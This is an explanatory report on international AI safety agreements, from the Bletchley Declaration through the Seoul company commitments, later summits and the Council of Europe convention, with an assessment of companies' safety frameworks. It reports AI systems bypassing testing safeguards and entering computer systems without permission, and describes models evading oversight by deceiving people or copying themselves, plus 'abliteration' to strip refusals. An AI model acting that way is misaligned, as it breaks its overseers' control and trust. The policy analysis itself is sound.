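# International AI agreements: what governments and companies have agreed on AI safety, and what is missing

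## What counts as an international agreement on AI?

International agreements on AI safety are written commitments in which governments, sometimes with companies, set out how they will handle the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Governments have made many of them since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Few create legal duties, and they differ in who has to do what. Some are promises by companies, some are statements by presidents and ministers, and others are working arrangements between government testing bodies. A convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, is a treaty.

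### Frontier AI and its dangers

Most of these texts concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program and analyse images, while a narrow system does one job, such as reading X-rays. Because the definition is relative, a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one in 2026. Drafters who want a fixed threshold often use compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations. Before training starts, a developer can estimate a model's compute much more easily than its abilities. But better training methods produce the same abilities with less compute, so a compute threshold goes out of date.

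One of three recurring dangers is misuse, in which someone uses a model to attack computer networks or to make biological or chemical weapons. Both uses appear in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands and signed by nine governments and nine companies. Financial authorities already treat the cyber danger as a present one. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, warned that frontier models may increase the speed, scale and sophistication of cyberattacks. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, backed the warning in *The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warns against frontier AI models*.

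Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop or correct it. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), written by a group of leaders in September 2026, said that capable systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and entered real-world computer systems without permission.

The last danger is a cross-border accident, in which a failure in one country harms people in another. For example, hospitals in ten countries might depend on one model that breaks down. The policy makers who signed the Paris Declaration accepted that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage of this kind. The three dangers overlap. If a system escaped from a test and disabled a foreign power grid, that would be both a loss of control and a cross-border accident.

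### Why one country's rules do not suffice

Companies in a few countries build frontier models and people everywhere use them, so most governments can regulate use but not development. They also cannot count on access to the models. In June 2026 the United States restricted foreign governments, companies and individuals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic, and the EU responded by calling for cooperation, according to MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) describe an unpleasant choice between adopting foreign systems, which means depending on whichever states control them, and holding back, which risks falling behind economically and militarily.

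Under national law, a state with a large market can set conditions for selling AI there, as the EU does with its AI Act, and a state that is home to developers can regulate how models are trained. But sales conditions do not easily cover a model that a company trains and uses only inside its own offices abroad, and a government that restrains its own developers has no assurance that rival governments will restrain theirs. Parallel national laws could in principle solve this, but each government would want assurance that the others were upholding theirs, which in effect means wanting an agreement.

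Trained models are hard to control because they can be copied. A model consists of weights (also known as parameters), which are numbers stored in files that a thief can copy. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models. Once people in fifty countries have downloaded one, no government can recall it. Users can also remove the safeguards, for example by "abliteration", a way of editing the weights so that the model no longer refuses harmful requests. The developers who signed the Paris Declaration acknowledged this risk, along with the value of open-weight models for research. They also promised to be able to shut models down, but only where the operations are "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies.

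### From company promise to treaty

It helps to think of the instruments as a ladder of rising legal force.

A voluntary commitment, the least binding kind of agreement, is a company's public promise that no court or regulator can enforce as such. The best-known example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in Seoul in May 2024. Such promises have the advantage of coming from the people who train the models, and a company can make them quickly, but it can drop them just as quickly.

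A political declaration is a public statement by governments that creates no legal duty. You can usually recognize one by its verbs. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants "affirm" that developers "should" make AI safe, which creates no obligation that anyone could breach. Digital Watch's *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety* puts the number of supporting nations at 28. Two governments can also make a declaration together, as in the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

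Technical arrangements are agreements between agencies rather than between heads of government. They settle which tests officials run, what results they share, and whom they call when something goes wrong. Most of these agencies are AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, though their names vary by country. Britain launched the first one around the time of the Bletchley summit. Ministers told the UK Parliament that its purpose was to build the state's own capacity for safety testing and research. In 2024 a group of institutes founded what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Agencies often write their arrangements down as a memorandum of understanding. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* describes this as a less formal instrument that covers operational or technical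 detail and needs no ratification. Whether a memorandum is legally binding depends on what its parties intended.

The strongest form of international agreement is a treaty, which binds its parties under international law. The United Nations Treaty Collection lists four conditions for a treaty. The parties must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, which rules out companies. They must intend to create legal rights and duties. The agreement must be governed by international law, and it must be in writing.

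A document's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. Britain and China's 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a treaty, but the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is not. France published the Paris text of November 2026 under a different heading, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but this did not change its legal status. The text has no clause on ratification or entry into force, and half of its original signatories are companies. Declarations sometimes become binding over time. Parts of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments did not originally intend to be binding, may have become so under customary international law.

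The ladder ranks agreements by legal force, not by effect. An informal arrangement that gives government testers access to a model before its release may well change more than a treaty of general principles.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty starts with negotiation. Each state sends delegates, who normally carry a document called "full powers" to prove that they may act for it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need one. The delegates argue over a draft until enough of them can accept the text.

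Adoption then fixes that text. By default, all the participating states must consent. A conference convened for the purpose can adopt a treaty by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. An international organisation usually adopts a treaty by a resolution of a representative body. The Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe (2024) adopted the AI convention on 17 May 2024.

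In many negotiations the chair seeks consensus instead of a vote, and the text passes if no state formally objects. One determined government can therefore delay or weaken the text. Voting would not fix this, because adoption binds nobody and a state that loses the vote can stay out. If the treaty is pointless without that state, outvoting it achieves little. States can hold similar vetoes after adoption. For instance, an amendment to the Council of Europe's convention takes effect only when every party has accepted it.

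The next step is signature. A signature can be enough to bind two states to a routine agreement, but not when a treaty requires ratification. In that case, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), signing shows that a state is willing to continue the process and entitles it to ratify. Signing also creates a modest duty to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

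When a state ratifies a treaty, it accepts the treaty as binding. The time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. The European Parliament consented to the Council of Europe's convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, about twenty months after signing. A state that did not sign in time can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

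A reservation is a declaration by which a state tries to exempt itself from certain provisions of a treaty or change how they apply to it. Reservations bring in governments that would otherwise stay out, but they leave the parties with different obligations. They may not contradict the treaty's object and purpose, other states may object to them, and the drafters can forbid them or allow only some. The Council of Europe (2024) allows only one kind in its AI convention, for federal states whose regions hold some of the relevant powers.

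Most treaties with many parties enter into force only after a set number of states have ratified them, and some require particular kinds of state among that number. This can take years. Britain ratified the main treaty on treaties in June 1971, but it did not enter into force until January 1980, according to the UK government's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980). The AI convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's, on 23 October 2026. The United States has signed but not ratified, so the convention would not bind it even if it entered into force tomorrow, because a treaty binds only states that have consented to be bound.

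The last step is domestic law, because a treaty on AI binds states, and its duties normally reach companies only through a national law or regulator. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through its existing AI Act. A government without such a law would have to write one or find other measures.

Negotiators can spread an agreement over several treaties. A framework convention sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols, which states ratify separately. Governments adopted a framework convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985, then set specific obligations in the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

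### Five tests for any agreement

The type of an instrument settles its legal force and not much else. Five questions get at the rest.

1. Who is in it? The number of signatories matters less than whether they include the states and companies that build frontier models. Lists also grow. Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission put their names to the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, and a day later the count of countries stood at 21, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.
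2. What does it require? Look for an act that somebody could fail to perform. A developer can fail to publish its test results. It can hardly fail to "recognize the importance" of good governance.
3. By when? Without a date, a party that has done nothing can always reply that it is still working on it.
4. Who checks? Verification is the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. A company's report on itself is the weakest form, and an outside inspector is only as good as the access that the company or government allows.
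5. What follows a breach? The answer can be public criticism, a fine, a court case or nothing. Treaties are not always stricter here: parties that disagree over the Council of Europe's convention must seek a settlement by negotiation or some other peaceful means of their choice.

In an invented example, six governments sign the Northport Pact in 2027. From 1 January 2028, every developer in their countries is to notify a national agency 30 days before training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The governments will also "endeavour to share" these notices with one another.

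Only two of the six governments have frontier developers in their countries, so most frontier training happens outside the pact. The duty to notify is precise and has a date, but the duty to share is vague and has none, so a government that shares nothing can still say that it endeavoured to. Only the company measures the compute, and an agency will learn of a training run only if the company reports it. A company could also stay below the compute threshold by improving an open-weight model with a modest amount of further training. The pact has no provision for breach. One of the two governments has passed a law with fines, but in the other country a company that ignores the rule risks only some bad press. The most useful amendment would probably be to give the agencies a right to inspect the records of large data centres.

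### The main instruments

| Instrument | Date | Type | Parties | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima process code of conduct | October 2023 | Voluntary code for developers | G7 governments issued it; companies may follow it | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Political declaration | 28 nations, by Digital Watch's count | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Adopted May 2024; open for signature since September 2024 | Treaty (framework convention) | 21 signatories, one ratification (October 2026) | Binding on states that ratify, once in force; not in force in October 2026 |
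| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary commitment | AI companies | None |
| The Network | 2024 | Technical arrangement | AI safety institutes | None |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Political declaration | Governments at the AI Action Summit | None |
| Call for Control | September 2026 | Political declaration | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission president at launch | None |
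| Paris Declaration | November 2026 | Political declaration with company commitments | Nine governments and nine companies | None |
| UK–Norway statement of intent | November 2026 | Political declaration | Two governments | None |

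## What did governments agree at Bletchley and later summits?

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four AI summits, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and issued at least one joint text at each. All of these texts are political declarations. They are alike on two of the five tests, because governments named no one to check whether they kept their commitments and set no consequence for breaking them. The texts differ in who signed, what the signatories agreed to do and by when.

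| Text | Who joined | Most specific undertaking | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Support a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety | None, except to meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration, with a statement of intent on safety science, 21 May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, without China | Work towards an international network on safety science | None |
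| Seoul ministerial statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Identify thresholds at which risks become severe | Proposals before the Paris summit (an "ambition") |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the United States and the United Kingdom | Start a global dialogue and a scientific panel under the UN | None |
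| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations by 24 February 2026, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom | None; participants "take note" of voluntary initiatives | None |

### Bletchley, November 2023

Most of the Bletchley Declaration explains why frontier AI is a shared problem. In the text published by the UK government, the participants warned of misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the result could be "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They considered the problem urgent because the models' capabilities are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict.

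In the declaration, the participants say developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" to make their systems safe through testing and evaluation, but only "encourage" companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The governments' own agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each write their own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ". A government could therefore pass no AI law without breaking the declaration.

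The main achievement at Bletchley was that the United States and China both signed the declaration. Together they control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. An agreement that lacks either country leaves out a large share of frontier development. The UK government (2023) named both in the opening lines of its announcement. Neither country promised much, but both endorsed the same description of the danger, including loss of control, and negotiators on either side can cite it. The two countries did not both sign another summit text until New Delhi.

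The declaration contains nothing that outsiders could use to judge whether it succeeded. The participants set no threshold above which a model counts as too dangerous and no deadline for their domestic policies, and they created no body to review their actions. Their only dated promise was to meet again in 2024, which they did.

A smaller group, without China, went further on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement of the session's conclusions, covers ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments and companies agreed at the session that states would help test the next generation of models before deployment. A chair's statement is weaker than a joint declaration because it is the host's record of a meeting,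 but this one concerned something a company could do or fail to do. From the start, then, the series had a wide group that included China and described the risk, and a narrower group of the United States and its partners that discussed testing.

### The scientific report

Britain also used the summit to commission a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The UK Parliament heard that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, would lead it. The report was later renamed the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI and is now called the International AI Safety Report. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, an international panel of experts was to write it in two parts. The interim report came out just as the Seoul summit opened, and the full report was due for the Paris summit.

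Bengio and a colleague presented the draft in November 2024 to an expert group of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD (2025) recorded the main findings. The panel sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (harms to society at large). Technical methods can reduce all of these, but every method has limits. Experts disagreed about some of the risks, mainly because they expected AI to advance at different speeds. This disagreement is easier to resolve than it sounds, because a panel that reports repeatedly can check earlier forecasts against what happened.

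The report is meant to give policymakers evidence, and governments with opposite policies can accept the same evidence. Several members of the OECD group wanted to keep the science and the policy responses in separate kinds of report. The drawback is that nobody has to act on the findings. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU said they would use such assessments to guide their policies "where appropriate", so each of them can decide when to do so.

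### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit, where sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments. Governments issued three texts of their own, which are easy to confuse.

Leaders meeting on the first day of the AI Seoul Summit issued the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). The signatories were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, the same governments that had joined the Bletchley session on testing. They treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as goals that belong together, a first step away from Bletchley, which had been billed as a summit on safety. They backed the creation of AI safety institutes and continued to support the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, but only noted the companies' new commitments.

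The second text, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, is an annex to the first and has the same signatories. It commits governments to very little. The steps they intend to take "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building tests together, and the plan for an international network is a "shared ambition". The statement still led the institutes to found the Network later that year. Vague wording probably did less harm here than elsewhere because some signatories already had agencies with an interest in carrying out the plans. Japan, for instance, had launched its institute in February.

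On the second day, ministers from a larger group adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The Bletchley text had referred to risks in biotechnology, but the ministers described particular capabilities. They said severe risks could come from a model that gives non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or from one that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers recognised that they were responsible for setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own countries, and for promoting credible outside evaluation of dangerous models.

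China did not join them. CSIS noted that the organisers had invited it only to the ministerial day. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024) says China attended, but it is not on the list of governments that adopted the statement. Brazil and Ireland, which had been at Bletchley, are also missing, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* stressed that China had taken part in the discussions but did not explain why it had stayed off the list. The first summit text with a specific plan for frontier AI, six months after Bletchley, was therefore adopted without one of the two countries that matter most.

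### The promise on risk thresholds

That plan concerned thresholds, which are points fixed in advance at which a developer has to take extra precautions. A threshold can be an amount of compute, a capability (such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen), or a level of risk, expressed as a probability of harm. The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set limits beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would decide where risks become severe.

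No other undertaking in the series is as specific about both content and timing. The OECD surveyed 166 experts and received 45 responses to a public consultation. Researchers presented the preliminary results in November 2024, at the same meeting where Bengio presented the scientific report. The participants agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted several kinds of threshold for different purposes, all verifiable by outsiders. But they pointed out that no reliable method exists for estimating the risks, that some of the people setting thresholds have a stake in where they are set, and that experts disagree about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

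On 7 February 2025, days before leaders gathered in Paris, Britain's AI institute and the OECD held a panel on risk thresholds for frontier AI. OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, the event's announcement, cited the Seoul ministers' ambition as part of the background. The panel included people from Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's AI Office, as well as from the nuclear and aviation industries, which have long used numerical limits. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than about once in a billion flight hours. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants doubted anyone could set such a number for frontier AI, because the systems keep changing, have many uses and have little record of past accidents. Others replied that nuclear power had also been new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds.

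The panel ended with a list of open questions, including what to do once a model crosses a threshold. Neither the Paris summit statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions thresholds. The governments had called their plan an ambition, so strictly speaking they broke no promise, but the date passed and the plan produced no shared thresholds. Less than nine months was perhaps too short for a problem this hard, but that does not explain why leaders said nothing about continuing the work.

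Developers meanwhile set their own thresholds, mostly for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that acts autonomously. Companies therefore decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, which is close to what the OECD's experts had advised against. Measurement can show how dangerous a model is, but several of those experts pointed out that how much danger to tolerate is a value judgement. It is hard to see why a company should make that judgement for everyone else.

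### Paris, February 2025

France took over the summit series and changed its focus. It renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and the organisers hoped to boost investment in European AI, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

The priorities in the statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) include access to AI for poorer countries, innovation without market concentration, the future of work and environmental sustainability. At the summit, founding members launched a platform to fund and support AI in the public interest. Participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and reaffirmed that they would start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel under the United Nations.

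The statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of the voluntary commitments made there, then turned to information integrity and transparency. They did not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control, the testing of frontier models, or the scientific report that the series had commissioned for this summit.

China signed the declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, apparently for opposite reasons. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the British minister Twycross (2025) explained that the government agreed with much of the text but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and had too little on the harder questions of national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC (*UK and US refuse to sign international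 AI declaration*) that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. A year later Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less in it about global governance. This gives some reason to doubt the government's explanation, since either it had lowered its standard by then or it had not given all its reasons for refusing to sign the earlier declaration.

The United States declined to explain itself, the Law Gazette reported, so the best evidence of its reasons is the speech its vice president gave at the summit. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but to talk about opportunity. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off and would favour the companies already in the lead. He also warned foreign governments against "tightening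 the screws" on American technology firms. He still called for international regimes that foster AI instead of strangling it, which leaves room for some kinds of agreement, though probably not for one that lets an outside body delay an American model.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, which was the first in the Global South and far larger than the others. About 600,000 people attended in person, according to Singh and colleagues, along with 22 heads of state or government. India wanted to move the discussion away from how a few companies build the best models and towards how everyone else gets to use them.

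Counts of the New Delhi Declaration's signatories differ because governments kept joining. When it was published on 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it. Three days later, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the combined total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Singh and colleagues later counted 92 countries, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. By any of these counts, it has more signatories than any other declaration in the summit series. They include all the G7 countries, China and Russia.

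The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has little substance. In it, the participants "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses, a network of scientific institutions and several sets of guidelines. They describe almost all of these as voluntary. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the text included no concrete commitments.

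The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration. In a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants instead recognise the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures and policies that enable innovation. At Bletchley, governments had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the potential risks and of ways to address them, whereas in New Delhi they observed that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important".

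Nothing in the declaration conflicts with the position the United States took at the summit, which helps explain why it could accept this text after refusing the one in Paris. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the summit that Washington rejected centralised oversight of AI. He urged other countries to build their own AI capabilities on American technology.

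Companies made separate promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which were signed by thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian firm Sarvam AI. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, so that researchers can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve the testing of their models in languages and cultures that current tests cover poorly. Both pledges are useful. The pledge to publish statistics also meets the second test fairly well, since anyone can see whether a company has done it. The pledge on testing has some bearing on safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language in which nobody has tested it. But neither pledge covers what a company should do with a model that turns out to be dangerous.

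Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Nolan that participants had discussed loss of control and threats to national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this appeared in the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would start a process leading to binding agreements.

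### Did the series lose its purpose?

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. People who follow the summits disagree about whether they still serve their original purpose. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists three original aims: to strengthen the science of frontier risk, to give companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and to build cooperation on risks that cross borders. By that standard, Paris was a step back, and New Delhi did nothing to reverse it. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* says the Paris organisers sidelined the 100 scientists behind the International AI Safety Report and left no room in the programme to follow up on what companies had promised in Seoul.

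Defenders of the later summits think the original purpose was too narrow. An article published by eTrade for all describes Paris as a success that ended Bletchley's concentration on one family of risks and restored some balance. Singh and colleagues also raise the question of legitimacy, arguing that if only the countries that build frontier models set the agenda, the resulting rules may entrench their lead. Governments of countries that only use AI have good reason to care about price, access and whether a model works in their languages, and they are more likely to support a future safety rule if they helped make it.

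This is a fair case for a broader summit but a weaker one for dropping frontier safety from the text, because a summit could include more countries and still address safety. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were already at Bletchley with the United States and China, and all of them accepted a declaration about catastrophic harm. Few if any of the countries that joined later build frontier models, so their signatures add little to the summits' influence over how those models are made. The change in American policy seems to explain the lack of substance in the New Delhi text better than the number of participants does. When the United States returned as a signatory, the declaration relied on voluntary measures and left safety out.

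The critics may overrate what was lost when safety stopped leading the agenda. The plan for shared thresholds was made while safety still led it, and had produced nothing by its deadline. The summits' most successful results required no agreement on rules: a scientific report, a network of testing agencies and regular meetings of ministers. The report and the network can continue whatever a summit declaration contains. Governments that wanted stronger statements about frontier AI made them outside the series, where smaller groups issued the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration in the autumn of 2026.

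## What did AI companies promise in Seoul, and have they done it?

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to decide in advance what level of risk they would not accept, and to hold back any model whose risk they could not keep below that level. The promises appear in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which is also available in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Most of the companies have since written down how they will do this, though several never did. But the leading developers have weakened their promise to hold models back or attached conditions to it.

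### The commitments, clause by clause

The text has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs. The only deadline, in the preamble, was for each company to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it manages severe risks, by the Paris summit in February 2025.

In paragraph I, companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' lives, including before deployment. They promised to do this before and during training only "as appropriate", which lets each company decide whether to assess a model it is still building.

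In Paragraph II, companies promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They also promise to explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples and take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate". A note at the end adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

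Companies then describe their mitigations (paragraph III), such as changing how a model behaves or protecting unreleased weights from theft. Under paragraph IV, when a model reaches a threshold, they may continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it, and "in the extreme" they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The paragraph has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful, but each company runs its own tests and judges the results.

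The other four paragraphs cover maintaining this system and reporting on it. Companies promise to invest in better methods (V) and to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" (VI). They also promise to report publicly on what they have done, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information (VII). Finally, they promise to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models (VIII), so a company could comply with VIII by saying that no outsiders take part.

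The signatories also said that their approaches might change, and promised to explain any changes publicly. They named no one to check compliance and set no penalty for breaking the commitments.

### Who signed, and who published

The original sixteen companies came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and included one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Four more joined later, including the Chinese firms 01.AI and MiniMax. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's most prominent developers, are not on the list.

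METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows what each signatory had published by December 2025.

| Status in December 2025 | Signatories (* joined after the summit) |
|---|---|
| Safety framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic*, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia*, OpenAI, xAI |
| Related document only | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
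| Nothing published | 01.AI*, Inflection AI, MiniMax*, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the original sixteen had therefore done what they promised, at least in form. The deadline seems to have helped. In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, METR already listed the same twelve companies, although xAI had published only a draft. Over the next nine months, xAI finished its framework, but no additional signatory produced one. The companies that missed the deadline had faced no consequences, so they had little reason to hurry.

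The results are worse on a stricter count by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, which checked the sixteen companies against each part of the promise. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reported that most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every component. Meta is among them even though it has published a framework, so the two counts measure different things.

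### How a threshold leads to a safeguard

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 shows how a framework is supposed to work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

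Early in August 2026, OpenAI tested Astra over several days and combined the results with expert judgement. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. Making the announcement without waiting for proof is sensible when a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm.

OpenAI then added safeguards by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting its checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and increasing its monitoring. The monitoring alone had a compute overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 3 September, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. At first, only a group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity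 work, as OpenAI had announced before the release.

The threshold changed what OpenAI did, and the change was a real burden. The release still went ahead. Under the Seoul commitments, crossing a threshold calls for a halt only if safeguards fall short. An internal advisory group recommends which safeguards are enough, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. Outsiders cannot reverse the decision.

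Tests are often less conclusive than this. Anthropic's policy calls for stricter safeguards when a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. The company had switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, though a less cautious developer could have cited the same evidence as a reason to wait.

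### How good are the frameworks?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what the companies' policies share. Companies plan to test for severe risks and to respond with information security, deployment safeguards and some form of accountability. METR compares the documents without grading them, but two other groups have given grades.

The research group SaferAI produced the more detailed assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Young industries will do badly against a standard like this, so a more useful comparison is with what the companies already do. A hypothetical company that adopted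 the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54%, which means every developer could improve a lot by copying its rivals.

The gap was widest in governance, where a company following the best practices would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. These weaknesses are harder to excuse than weaknesses in, for example, measuring the risk of losing control of a model, because appointing a risk officer requires no new science, while methods for measuring that risk barely exist.

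The study also bears on paragraph II. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" without any measurable condition. Most also wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has broken such a promise. Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than its framework says.

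The second assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers conduct as well as documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D, Z.ai a D- and Mistral an F. Sixteen months after the deadline, the institute was still urging Z.ai and Mistral to publish a full framework.

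xAI's case shows why counting published frameworks can mislead. The reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment. If they are right, xAI has a framework but lacks the part that paragraph IV is about.

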